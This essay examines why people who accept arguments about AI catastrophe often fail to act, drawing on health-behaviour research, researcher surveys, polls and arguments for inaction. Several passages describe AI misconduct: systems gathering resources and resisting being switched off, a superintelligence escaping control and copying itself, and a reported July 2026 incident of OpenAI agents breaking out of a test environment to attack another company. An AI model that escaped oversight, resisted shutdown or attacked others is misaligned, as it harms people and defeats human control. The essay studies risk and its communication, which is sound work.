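# Why people who know the arguments about AI risk often do not act on them, and how to communicate a risk that builds slowly

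## What is a slow-building risk, and how can someone know about it and still not act?

A slow-building risk is one whose cause grows in steps that each look nearly normal, while the main harm lies ahead. Climate change is a familiar example. Some researchers think artificial intelligence (AI) is another, because each new system is somewhat more capable than the last, daily life goes on much as before, and any great harm would come later. A person can understand and agree with this reasoning without changing what they do. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that many people, including decision-makers, now know that AI might cause a catastrophe. He worries that societies could "sleepwalk" into one anyway because prevention never became a priority.

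Some everyday risks also build slowly. Radon is an invisible, odorless radioactive gas that seeps from the soil into houses. A single evening in the basement does no noticeable harm, but the risk of lung cancer rises with the concentration and the length of exposure. Maier, Hayes and Munday (2023), in *Using the precaution adoption process model and the health belief model*, report that 52% of Canadian households outside apartment buildings had heard of radon in 2017, and 7% had tested for it. Saving too little for old age is similar, because missing one month's contribution makes no noticeable difference and the shortfall shows only decades later. In a 2001 survey at a large American employer, 68% of employees felt that they were saving too little, and 24% planned to save more soon. According to *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, 3% did.

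A slow-building risk is closely related to what crisis management scholars call a "creeping crisis". *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines this as a threat to shared values or life-sustaining systems that evolves over time and space, has precursor events, gets varying amounts of attention, and meets an inadequate response from the authorities. Its examples include antibiotic resistance and COVID-19, which surprised politicians and hospitals even though it arrived in full view. The International Risk Governance Council uses the term "slow-developing catastrophic risks". Its *Governance principles for slow-developing risks that may have potentially catastrophic consequences* emphasizes developments that non-experts can hardly discern at first and that may end in an abrupt shift of the whole system.

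Boin and colleagues include a poor response in their definition. "Slow-building risk" describes only the danger, so the term applies whether people respond too little, too much or about right.

### Two forms of AI risk

The argument for taking AI risk seriously begins with the fact that several companies are trying to build systems that match or surpass human experts at practically any cognitive task. A very capable system could have almost any goal, good or bad (philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis). It would have reason to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help with nearly any goal (instrumental convergence). Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system behaves as its developers intend, and even one that obeyed perfectly could give a company or a government power to abuse. Continuing to build without solving these problems therefore means accepting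 some chance of a disaster that nobody could undo. People who accept every step of this argument still disagree widely about how large that chance is.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control, that ends humanity or permanently cripples its prospects. An accumulative risk is the possibility that smaller disruptions pile up and weaken society's resilience until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that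 existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these alone. Kasirzadeh compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

Both decisive and accumulative risks build slowly. In the decisive case, capability grows gradually but the damage comes all at once, so a person who watches for damage may see very little until late. Bengio argues that the end could come quickly because one system as good as the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, all working on better AI. In the accumulative case, the damage is visible early, but in pieces that each look like a separate and fairly ordinary problem. Kasirzadeh draws this path as a zigzag with partial recoveries. According to Boin and colleagues, such recoveries mislead people because attention fades when authorities deal well with a symptom, and the underlying threat then regains momentum.

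A weakness of the accumulative hypothesis is that Kasirzadeh leaves open how to locate the critical threshold, which makes it hard to tell a society nearing collapse from one with many manageable problems. The decisive hypothesis has a similar problem, since nobody can say in advance which increase in capability would be the dangerous one.

### From argument to action

Between meeting the argument and doing something about it lie at least eight steps, and people can stop at any of them.

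1. **Hearing it.** Many people never meet the argument, or meet it once and forget it. Of 2,390 people interested in testing for radon, only 20% decided to test after a single encounter with the information, while 65% needed two to five, as *The efficacy of public health information for encouraging radon gas awareness* reports.
2. **Finding it valid.** A listener may reject a premise, for instance that machines could ever reach human-level ability, or may distrust whoever is making the case.
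3. **Believing the conclusion.** Someone can fail to find the flaw and still suspect that there is one.
4. **Feeling concern.** The belief may stay a number with no picture attached, and Bengio doubts that the people who know of the danger imagine it at all vividly.
5. **Ranking it high.** Concern about AI competes with concern about war, rent and children; pollsters find majorities worried about loss of control who nonetheless place AI low on their list of problems.
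6. **Intending to act.** A person may see nothing useful to do, or may conclude on reflection that acting is not worth the cost.
7. **Acting.** The intention can lose out to forgetfulness, to a missed opportunity or to present bias, the extra weight that people give to costs falling now.
8. **Persisting.** People give up early, or stop checking whether they are getting anywhere.

Most people can fail to complete all eight steps even when no single step stops many of them. If, for illustration, four in five of the people who reach each step get past it, only about one in six will complete all eight (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17).

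People don't always go through these steps in order. Some feel dread before they have weighed any argument, and some act because their friends do. Still, psychologists have tested a similar sequence. The precaution adoption process model, which Neil Weinstein largely developed, has seven stages: unaware of the precaution, aware but not engaged, trying to decide, decided not to act, decided to act, acting, and keeping it up. People who decide not to act leave the sequence, and they are in a different stage from people who never made up their minds.

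*Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change* (Weinstein et al., 1998) studied homeowners in Columbus, Ohio, where at least 64% of homes had radon above the government's suggested action level. Only 3.8% of those who met the study's other criteria had never heard of radon, so ignorance of its existence explained almost none of the failure to test. Another 20.6% had never thought about testing, 20.4% were undecided, 18.1% had decided against it, 7.9% had decided to test but had not yet done so, and 29.2% had tested.

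The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,897 homeowners who, after watching a short film of basic facts, were either undecided or had decided to test. One group got a five-minute video arguing that their own home probably had a problem, and another got a five-minute video on how to test, with an order form for kits from $7. A third group got both, and a control group got neither. Nine or ten weeks after participants returned their questionnaires, interviewers asked what they had done. The video about the danger was relatively better at getting undecided people to decide, while the how-to video was relatively better at getting kit orders from people who had already decided to test.

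This is fairly good evidence that different obstacles stop people at different stages, and that more information about a danger can help one person act and be nearly useless to another. But it has limits as a guide to AI, because the participants were volunteers, 77% of them college graduates, and radon testing is a cheap, specific, one-time act. The how-to video could work because there was a specific task to explain, and AI risk has no equivalent of the $7 test kit.

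### The gap between intending and doing

Even people who intend to act often don't, which psychologists call the intention–behaviour gap. Maier and colleagues found this gap in Ontario, where a public health agency offered radon tests to 1,566 homeowners who had signed up for them. Almost 450 never picked up the kit. Of the 1,118 who did, nearly 94% completed the test, so most of the people who dropped out did so before collecting a kit.

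Surveys can overstate how much intentions affect behaviour. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites a synthesis of 422 studies in which intention and later behaviour correlate at 0.53, a strong association by the standards of the field. But a person who already exercises will both intend to exercise and do it, and the correlation doesn't show whether the intention or the habit is responsible. Finding out requires an experiment that strengthens the intentions of a randomly chosen group and compares their later behaviour with that of a group left alone.

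Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. Intentions shifted by d = 0.66 and behaviour by less, d = 0.36. Here d is the difference between the treated and comparison groups' averages, measured in standard deviations (the usual spread of scores around an average). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group had a stronger intention to act than about 75% of the comparison group, but outdid only about 64% of it in actual behaviour. Because the two figures measure shifts on different scales, they don't show what share of people carried out their intentions.

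Some of that shift may not have come from intentions. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, point to 15 further studies in the same meta-analysis whose treatments had no significant effect on intentions (d = 0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. So treatments also work in other ways, perhaps by making people more confident that they can act. Later reviews found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. Across 11 experiments on exercise, intentions rose by 0.45 and activity by only 0.15. Across 25 on exercise and diet, intentions rose by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41.

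Sheeran and Webb sort people by whether they intended to act and whether they acted, and report that the gap between intention and action comes mainly from "inclined abstainers", who meant to act and did not. The reasons are often ordinary, such as forgetting. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb cite, 8% of healthy young participants forgot an intended act after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. Intentions also fail more often when the goal is difficult or conflicts with other goals. Stable intentions predict behaviour much better than unstable ones. Conner and Norman cite a study in which intention and behaviour correlated at 0.60 among people whose intentions held steady and at 0.27 among people whose intentions wavered.

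None of these experiments concerned AI. They show that a gap is normal, so a gap among people worried about AI needs no special explanation. They don't show how large it should be. This is only a guess, but the gap is probably wider for AI, because someone who takes up running gets most of the benefit, while someone who works to reduce AI risk carries the whole burden and shares the benefit with everyone.

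### A researcher who has changed nothing

A machine-learning researcher might put the chance of an AI catastrophe within the next twenty years at 10% and still have the same projects, employer and plans as before she made that estimate. Spread evenly over the period, 10% is about half a percent a year, so by her own estimate next year will very probably look like this one.

She has heard the argument and gives its conclusion some credence, but we can't tell from her number alone where she stopped. She may never have felt the 10% as more than a survey answer. She may have meant for two years to look into safety research and not got round to it. Or she may have thought hard about it and concluded, like people at the "decided not to act" stage, that nothing she could do would help. Her training doesn't guarantee that she will act promptly. In the radon study of 2,390 people, those who delayed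 longest were more likely to be men or to work in fields such as engineering and the physical sciences. Telling colleagues about her 10% might not help either. Sheeran and Webb describe evidence that when others notice an intention tied to someone's self-image, the person becomes less likely to carry it out, because they already feel like that sort of person.

What counts as acting depends on a person's position. For her, acting could mean moving some or all of her work to the control problem, declining a project she thinks is reckless, or just spending a month checking whether her 10% is well founded. An employee of a laboratory (a company that builds the most capable systems) has fewer colleagues in the same position and more leverage. She can raise objections before a release, ask to move to safety work, report a danger to a regulator or resign.

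A voter has less power alone. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public on AI, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that a voter's contribution is to raise the issue's salience, meaning its rank among the issues people care about. They reason that elites and institutions largely settle policy on questions the public ranks low. A voter can help raise salience by writing to a representative, joining a campaign, or letting the issue decide their vote.

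For an official, acting means drafting rules, paying for people who can inspect AI systems, or negotiating with other governments. Bengio's point about timing matters most here, because laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take years or decades to put in place, and nobody knows when they would have to be ready.

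## How large is the gap between concern and action on AI risk?

The closest thing to a direct measurement of this gap predates ChatGPT. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presented arguments for AI risk to them, and wrote again months later to ask whether anything had changed. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations.

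Gates emailed people to invite them to take part, and recalled a response rate usually below 5%. Gates thought sociable people who had time, wanted to help or wanted the payment were more likely to respond. The invitation mentioned the benefits and risks of AI but not AI safety, so it probably didn't attract only people who were already worried.

### Ninety-seven researchers hear the argument

One of the arguments was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 researchers who responded to it, 55 called it valid at some point. At least 18 of those 55 also called it invalid elsewhere in the same conversation, which means many of these opinions were not very settled.

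Gates also asked whether people would consider working on alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Of the 55 people who answered, 13 were potentially interested, though nearly all of them said they would need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. Those who were not interested mostly said that it wasn't their problem because they had other priorities, skills or positions. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first, and some felt too far from the forefront of the field to be useful. Many researchers also assumed that governments, the leading companies or society in general were dealing with the problem, or would in time.

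The figure of 24% (13 out of 55) is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments or who thought human-level AI would never arrive. If everyone who gave no answer was uninterested, the share falls to 13%.

Five to six months later, Gates contacted 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, about a dozen people, said it had led them to do something new at work. None of that dozen had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. With so few people, this may be chance, but it's a good reason not to assume that people who express interest will act on it.

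Subtracting the 15% who reported a new action from the 51% who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs doesn't measure the gap between concern and action, because some of the 51% may have become less worried, in which case doing nothing new makes sense. The "new action" could also be anything from reading a paper to changing projects. People were reporting on themselves to the person who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group. Still, if one conversation led about one person in seven to do something differently, that is a fairly large effect for an hour's work.

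### What researchers have said since

Gates's numbers are now out of date. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at top AI venues since 2016. It published its fourth round, with answers from December 2024, in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The imaginary researcher's 10% is therefore fairly typical. In the survey, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

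Few AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry about AI, which is evidence against the view that half the field fears a catastrophe and carries on regardless. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 and asked them, in an open question, to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were all more common answers, and 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

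Both results can be true. AI Impacts asked respondents to estimate the probability of a named catastrophe, while O'Donovan and colleagues left it to respondents to bring it up. A person can give extinction a 10% chance when asked and still worry mostly about fake news. Respondents may also hold the 10% estimate loosely. Those in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't give the automation of all occupations the same chance until 2098. It isn't clear why two such similar questions produce answers 56 years apart.

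The two teams also disagree about method. O'Donovan and colleagues think that the probability question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that O'Donovan's team had a response rate of 4% and excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. The team reports 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened the survey; the 4,260 people in the analysis are about 4% of the 99,516 it invited. AI Impacts is defending its own work, and its 2024 survey had a response rate of only 10%. Neither sample can show precisely what the whole field thinks.

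Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, turned objections from 42 of Gates's interviews into statements and sent them to 1,090 people, of whom 111 answered. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least 19% therefore agreed with both statements. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways, but the overlap shows that agreeing that researchers should be concerned commits people to little.

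Field also found that 63% of these experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, though it is one of the steps in the basic argument for taking AI risk seriously. The least concerned experts knew the least about such concepts, and Field concludes that communication should begin by explaining them. That may be right, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and about 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work.

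Experts who are concerned about AI disagree about which risks are most worrying. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three domains of AI risk, out of 24, that most worried them for 2025–2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% chose power centralization, the second most common. If the experts had chosen at random, each domain would have been chosen by 12.5% of them on average. Anyone who counts only alignment research as "action" will therefore miss people who are working on the danger that worries them most.

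### Inside the laboratories

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The company researchers, who are closest to the work, were less sceptical of explosive growth than the academics were.

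In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as writing that executives phrase things sensibly for the press while "the same people express fear privately". He says many people at OpenAI haven't taken in how much is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well but feel locked in a race. This is one former employee's account, but it describes two different gaps. More vivid information might help people who haven't taken in the stakes, but it would do little for those who understand them and believe a competitor will go ahead anyway.

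Days later Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who still works at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, as Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports. Resigning and staying can both be ways of acting on the same belief, so resignations alone are a poor measure of action. They would count Coxon but miss Hubinger, whose job is to reduce the danger.

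Researchers also increasingly say that they want the whole industry to change course. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those questioned in a survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. But a researcher may sincerely want everyone to stop and still keep working, because they see no point in stopping alone.

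### What the public says when asked

Polls measure at least three things: whether people are concerned about AI when asked, whether they want it regulated, and how high they rank it among other issues (its salience). These give very different impressions of how ready people are to act.

Concern is widespread. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% that it would escape human control. But concern often coexists with enthusiasm. In a 2025 survey of 30 countries cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and 52% agreed that these products make them nervous, so at least 11% agreed with both statements. Agreement with each statement had risen since the year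 before.

Support for regulation is high too. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Only 8% said it had done too much. Fear alone doesn't explain this, since 43% of people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive also said "too little".

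The figure depends heavily on the question. Stanford HAI cites another American survey in which 41% expected federal regulation not to go far enough, 27% expected it to go too far, and about a third were unsure. Annenberg's three substantive answers add up to 99%, leaving almost nobody undecided. The questions differ in other ways, but some of Annenberg's 65% probably had no firm opinion until an interviewer asked for one. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a still higher figure of 83% from an AI Policy Institute survey, but that figure combines people who want to regulate AI with people who want to slow it down. Someone could easily want safety rules for AI and also want it to arrive as soon as possible.

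The public looks least ready to act when people rank AI against other problems. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

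A year later Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). Concern may well have risen sharply since the earlier survey, but the two surveys can't establish a trend because Public First included countries such as Nigeria, India and Brazil and asked about the next five years. Both surveys predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company.

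### What people have done

Researchers have collected far less evidence about behaviour than about opinion. The useful records would be letters to representatives, donations, career changes and votes, ideally with people's reasons for acting. Without the reasons, even a good count can mislead. Annenberg found that 49% of Americans oppose a new data center in their area. If some of them object at a planning meeting, they are taking action about AI, but their reason may be their electricity bills rather than concern about AI risk.

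Votes are even harder to interpret. Candidates in the American midterm elections of November 2026 had positions on taxes, immigration and much else, so the results alone can't show how many voters had AI in mind. Many voters may not have known which way to vote on AI, even if they cared a great deal about it. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas, AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, at 24%.

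Trippenbach and colleagues use internet searches as a rough measure of public interest. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through a widely publicised 2023 statement on extinction risk, an open letter calling for a pause in development, and an international summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. This is decent evidence that the warnings led few people to look for more information. It is weaker evidence about action, since people can write to a politician without searching for either phrase.

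SmarterArticles also points out that people read a warning about extinction and then open a chatbot to draft an email. In the YouGov poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In Annenberg's survey, 67% of Americans had used AI at least a few times in the past month. I don't think it is much of a contradiction to worry about AI and still use it.

One customer who gives up chatbots barely slows AI companies, and people can use a product and still want it regulated, as most drivers do with cars.

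### Why polls overstate readiness to act

Telling a pollster that the government has done too little takes a few seconds, and the person who says it is assigning the work to the government. Likewise, a researcher who agrees that "technical AI researchers should be concerned" may be thinking mainly of other researchers. Pollsters also tend to ask about AI by itself, whereas in ordinary life a person deciding whether to spend an evening on it has to weigh it against everything else they could do.

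Questions about what people would do are somewhat better, but the answers can overstate what people will actually do. In 2019, 31% of the machine-learning researchers who answered one survey said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Most of them never faced that choice. Someone who is really deciding whether to resign may have to consider a mortgage, a visa or a team of colleagues, all of which a survey respondent can ignore. Even in experiments on ordinary health behaviour, where the stakes are lower, people's behaviour changes less than their intentions.

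The people who answer these surveys may also differ from those who don't. Only 17% of the researchers invited to that 2019 survey responded, and the other researcher surveys had even lower response rates. If people who care about AI risk are more willing to answer, the results overstate concern. They could instead understate it if the most worried people are too busy working on the problem or are tired of surveys.

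### Too little action compared with what?

To say that people do too little, we need some idea of how much they should do. One possible standard is the person's own. For example, the employees who felt they were saving too little for retirement fell short of a goal they themselves accepted. None of the figures above measures how many people think they personally should be doing more about AI. A researcher who believes the benefits outweigh the risks, as many do, is not doing too little by her own standard, even if someone else thinks she is badly wrong.

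The gap can also be measured against what the problem requires, and individual percentages can be misleading here. AI Impacts sent its 2024 invitation to 19,874 addresses. If 15% of those researchers, the share in Gates's follow-up, did something new at work, that would be almost 3,000 people. Whether that is enough depends on what they did and how many people the work can usefully absorb. Not every computer-vision specialist needs to switch to alignment. For the public, the requirement might be a few persistent letter-writers in the right districts or millions of voters.

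A better measurement would extend Gates's design. Researchers would ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is, what they think they should do about it and what they intend to do. Six months later, they would check what those people had done and compare it with what a group that never had the conversation had done. That would separate people who fail to do what they think they should from people who have considered the matter and decided they needn't do anything.

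## When is it reasonable not to act on an argument one accepts?

There are at least five decent reasons for someone who accepts that AI might cause a catastrophe to do nothing about it. Each has a reply, and how good the reply is depends a lot on who is giving the reason.

### Failing to refute an argument is not the same as believing it

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) says he thinks most people are right not to accept a conclusion just because the argument for it seems valid. He was responding to a friend in business who complained that he couldn't hire people with the basic skill of believing arguments, including those whose conclusions they disliked. When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rearranged the history of the ancient world, and found him completely convincing. Then he found the rebuttals completely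 convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive and contradicted one another. He concluded that on such subjects, finding an argument convincing told him almost nothing about whether it was true.

Not acting on a convincing argument can be reasonable for someone who also finds many false arguments convincing. Suppose that 5% of the surprising theories in some field are true, and that a layman finds 90% of the true ones convincing but also 80% of the false ones. When a theory convinces him, the chance that it is true rises from 5% to only about 5.6% (0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8)). For a specialist who is convinced by just as many of the true theories but only 10% of the false ones, it rises to about 32%. So the layman can find no flaw in the case for AI risk and reasonably remain unmoved.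 His nagging feeling that there is a catch may also be some evidence against it.

This defence is weaker for people who work on AI. Arguments about what a superintelligent system would do involve philosophy and economics as well as machine learning, so these people aren't perfect judges, but they should fall for fewer bad arguments about computers than a layman does. A layman who distrusts his own judgement still needs an opinion, and if he takes it from AI researchers, it will be something like the 10% that the median respondent gave in AI Impacts' survey.

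Anyone who has thought about the argument and puts the risk at 10% has presumably already allowed for a hidden flaw in it, because otherwise her number would be higher. If she then ignores the 10% because clever arguments are often wrong, she is counting the same doubt twice. If 10% was just something she told a survey, it isn't really her belief, and she still has to work out how likely she thinks the risk is.

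### One person changes little

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested people won't act for their common good unless their group is small or something forces or rewards contributions. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom writes that this soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* applies the same logic to pollution. If too few people pay for clean air, one more payment won't clean it, and if enough people pay, you can breathe clean air without paying.

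Preventing extinction is an extreme case, because everyone on Earth benefits whether or not they helped. Suppose some act, perhaps a year of work on safety, lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, the act saves 8 lives in expectation, not counting anyone who would be born later. But the person who does it improves her own chance of survival by only one in a billion. If she values reductions in her risk of death at a rate of $10 million per life, the benefit to her is worth one cent, while the benefit to everyone is worth $80 million at the same rate.

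A selfish person and an impartial person can therefore agree on every fact about AI, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether to give up the year. Most people are somewhere in between. A woman who cares about four relatives as much as herself, for example, gets five cents' worth.

Voting has the same structure. As the electorate grows, the chance of casting the decisive vote falls roughly in proportion, but the number of people who would benefit from a better government rises, so the two effects cancel out. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) concludes that voting is rational for a typical person even in a large election, if she cares about other people as well as herself.

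One in a billion is only an illustration. If 10,000 people could together cut the risk by one percentage point, each would account for one in a million on average, or 8,000 lives. But some well-meant efforts might raise the risk. Safety research can make AI systems more useful and so speed up the race to build them, and people in the field disagree about which projects do harm. The case for acting depends on the chance of helping minus the chance of hurting. Someone who honestly can't tell which is larger has a better excuse for not acting than someone who says only that her contribution would be small.

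A person may also accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and still think that developing it is worth the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and a superintelligent system might cure disease and ageing. Bostrom finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only people who already exist count. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes more mildly that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept even more risk.

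This could apply to someone who puts the risk of AI killing everyone at 10%, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a ten-year delay would result in the deaths of 600 million people, or 7.5% of the world's population. For people alive now, the delay would then be worth it only if it removed about three-quarters of the risk.

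In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. The sum leaves out everyone who might be born later, and including them makes extinction far worse and a ten-year delay comparatively minor. It also assumes that superintelligence would end death almost immediately, and nobody knows whether it would. Even if Bostrom is right, his argument against slowing AI down gives no reason to avoid safety work that doesn't slow it.

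### Waiting brings information

People who wait may learn something that changes their decision. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, a decision rule needs to account for this value when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is an opportunity to learn more.

Suppose a researcher could leave her field to work on AI safety. She would permanently give up 10 units of whatever she cares about, for an even chance of doing 24 units of good or none. Moving now is worth 2 units on average (0.5 × 24 − 10). If she could find out within a year whether the work is useful, and move only if it is, waiting would be worth 7 (0.5 × (24 − 10)), so she should wait. But if a year's delay halves the good she could do, waiting is worth only 1 (0.5 × (12 − 10)), and she should move now.

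Delay therefore has value when she will learn something, when the answer could change what she does, and when she can still act effectively afterwards, which may not be possible with AI. A government can close a safety programme if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but nobody can recall a system that has escaped human control. So for society as a whole, quasi-option value is mostly a reason to delay dangerous AI systems rather than precautions against them. Some precautions are exceptions, because a powerful new regulator or a surveillance scheme might also be hard to get rid of.

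People also cannot count on much warning. Bengio recalls that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, including him, expected its abilities to be decades away. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and the danger is spread evenly over the next twenty, then even if governments start today, half of the danger will come before the treaty takes effect. Waiting five years to start would raise that share to three-quarters.

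People who favour waiting often assume they will have a good moment to step in later. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligent system could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons and fail to switch it off. They could choose differently at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice, for example, is not to build a malevolent doomsday computer.

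Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work after a superintelligent system is built, because it could make money in financial markets, hack into weapons and copy itself before anyone switched it off. Not building it is more promising, but that works only if people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. This is fair evidence about 2023, when AI had done little visible damage, but companies might well behave differently after a serious accident. Still, someone who relies on a later checkpoint should want people to prepare for it now, for instance by working out what a dangerous system would look like in tests.

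### "If I do not build it, someone else will"

An employee of an AI laboratory can say that quitting would change nothing, because her employer would hire someone else, and if the company shut down, a competitor would build the same system. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how this looks to an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger. If she leaves, she gives up a salary of six or seven figures and perhaps some fame and power, and the world probably ends anyway. Elon Musk, who had earlier called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, gave a similar reason in June 2025 for joining the race: "you can either be a spectator or a participant."

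The replaceability argument is partly right. To judge what someone achieves by taking a job, it makes sense to compare the result with what would happen if the next candidate took it. For a junior engineer, the difference may be close to zero. Some employees think the next candidate would be worse. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* describes people who would rather be doing anything else but build superhuman AI because they believe the AI will kill everyone if they aren't involved. Its example is Coxon before he resigned.

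But laboratories pay their best researchers so much partly because the next candidate isn't as good. The argument is therefore most convincing for people who are easy to replace, and Musk, who could start a major AI company, was not one of them. Even if an engineer is perfectly replaceable, it follows only that resigning is useless, and she may still be able to do something where she is. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that a few committed employees can influence what a laboratory builds, whom it hires and whether its leaders keep their promises, though perhaps no employee could stop a release alone.

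The argument that others will build it anyway is also partly self-fulfilling. If the staff of five companies all keep building because the other four companies will, all five systems get built, even if everyone involved would prefer that nobody built any. They could avoid this by agreeing to stop together, and anyone who sincerely dislikes the race has good reason to support such an agreement. *Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that researchers who say China will otherwise build it first would at least bring up a treaty if they really expected both outcomes to be horrible. Bengio gives a similar answer to people who say the genie is out of the bottle. He accepts that most of the necessary science may already exist, but argues that rules would be worth having even if they only lowered the probability of a catastrophe.

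According to the supplement, replaceability probably doesn't explain most of what laboratories do. Its guess is that many people there have got used to extreme risks, or never quite believed what they were saying about them. This is speculation about other people's motives, but someone can give a good argument for staying while actually staying for the money.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

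A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a vast number of lives in return. You don't believe him, but he can always name a number so large that the expected value of paying looks good. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven is reason enough to live as a believer. Most people would keep the wallet even if they couldn't say exactly what was wrong with the calculation. Someone might feel the same about arguments for acting on AI risk, because extinction is so bad that almost any probability of it seems to justify almost any sacrifice.

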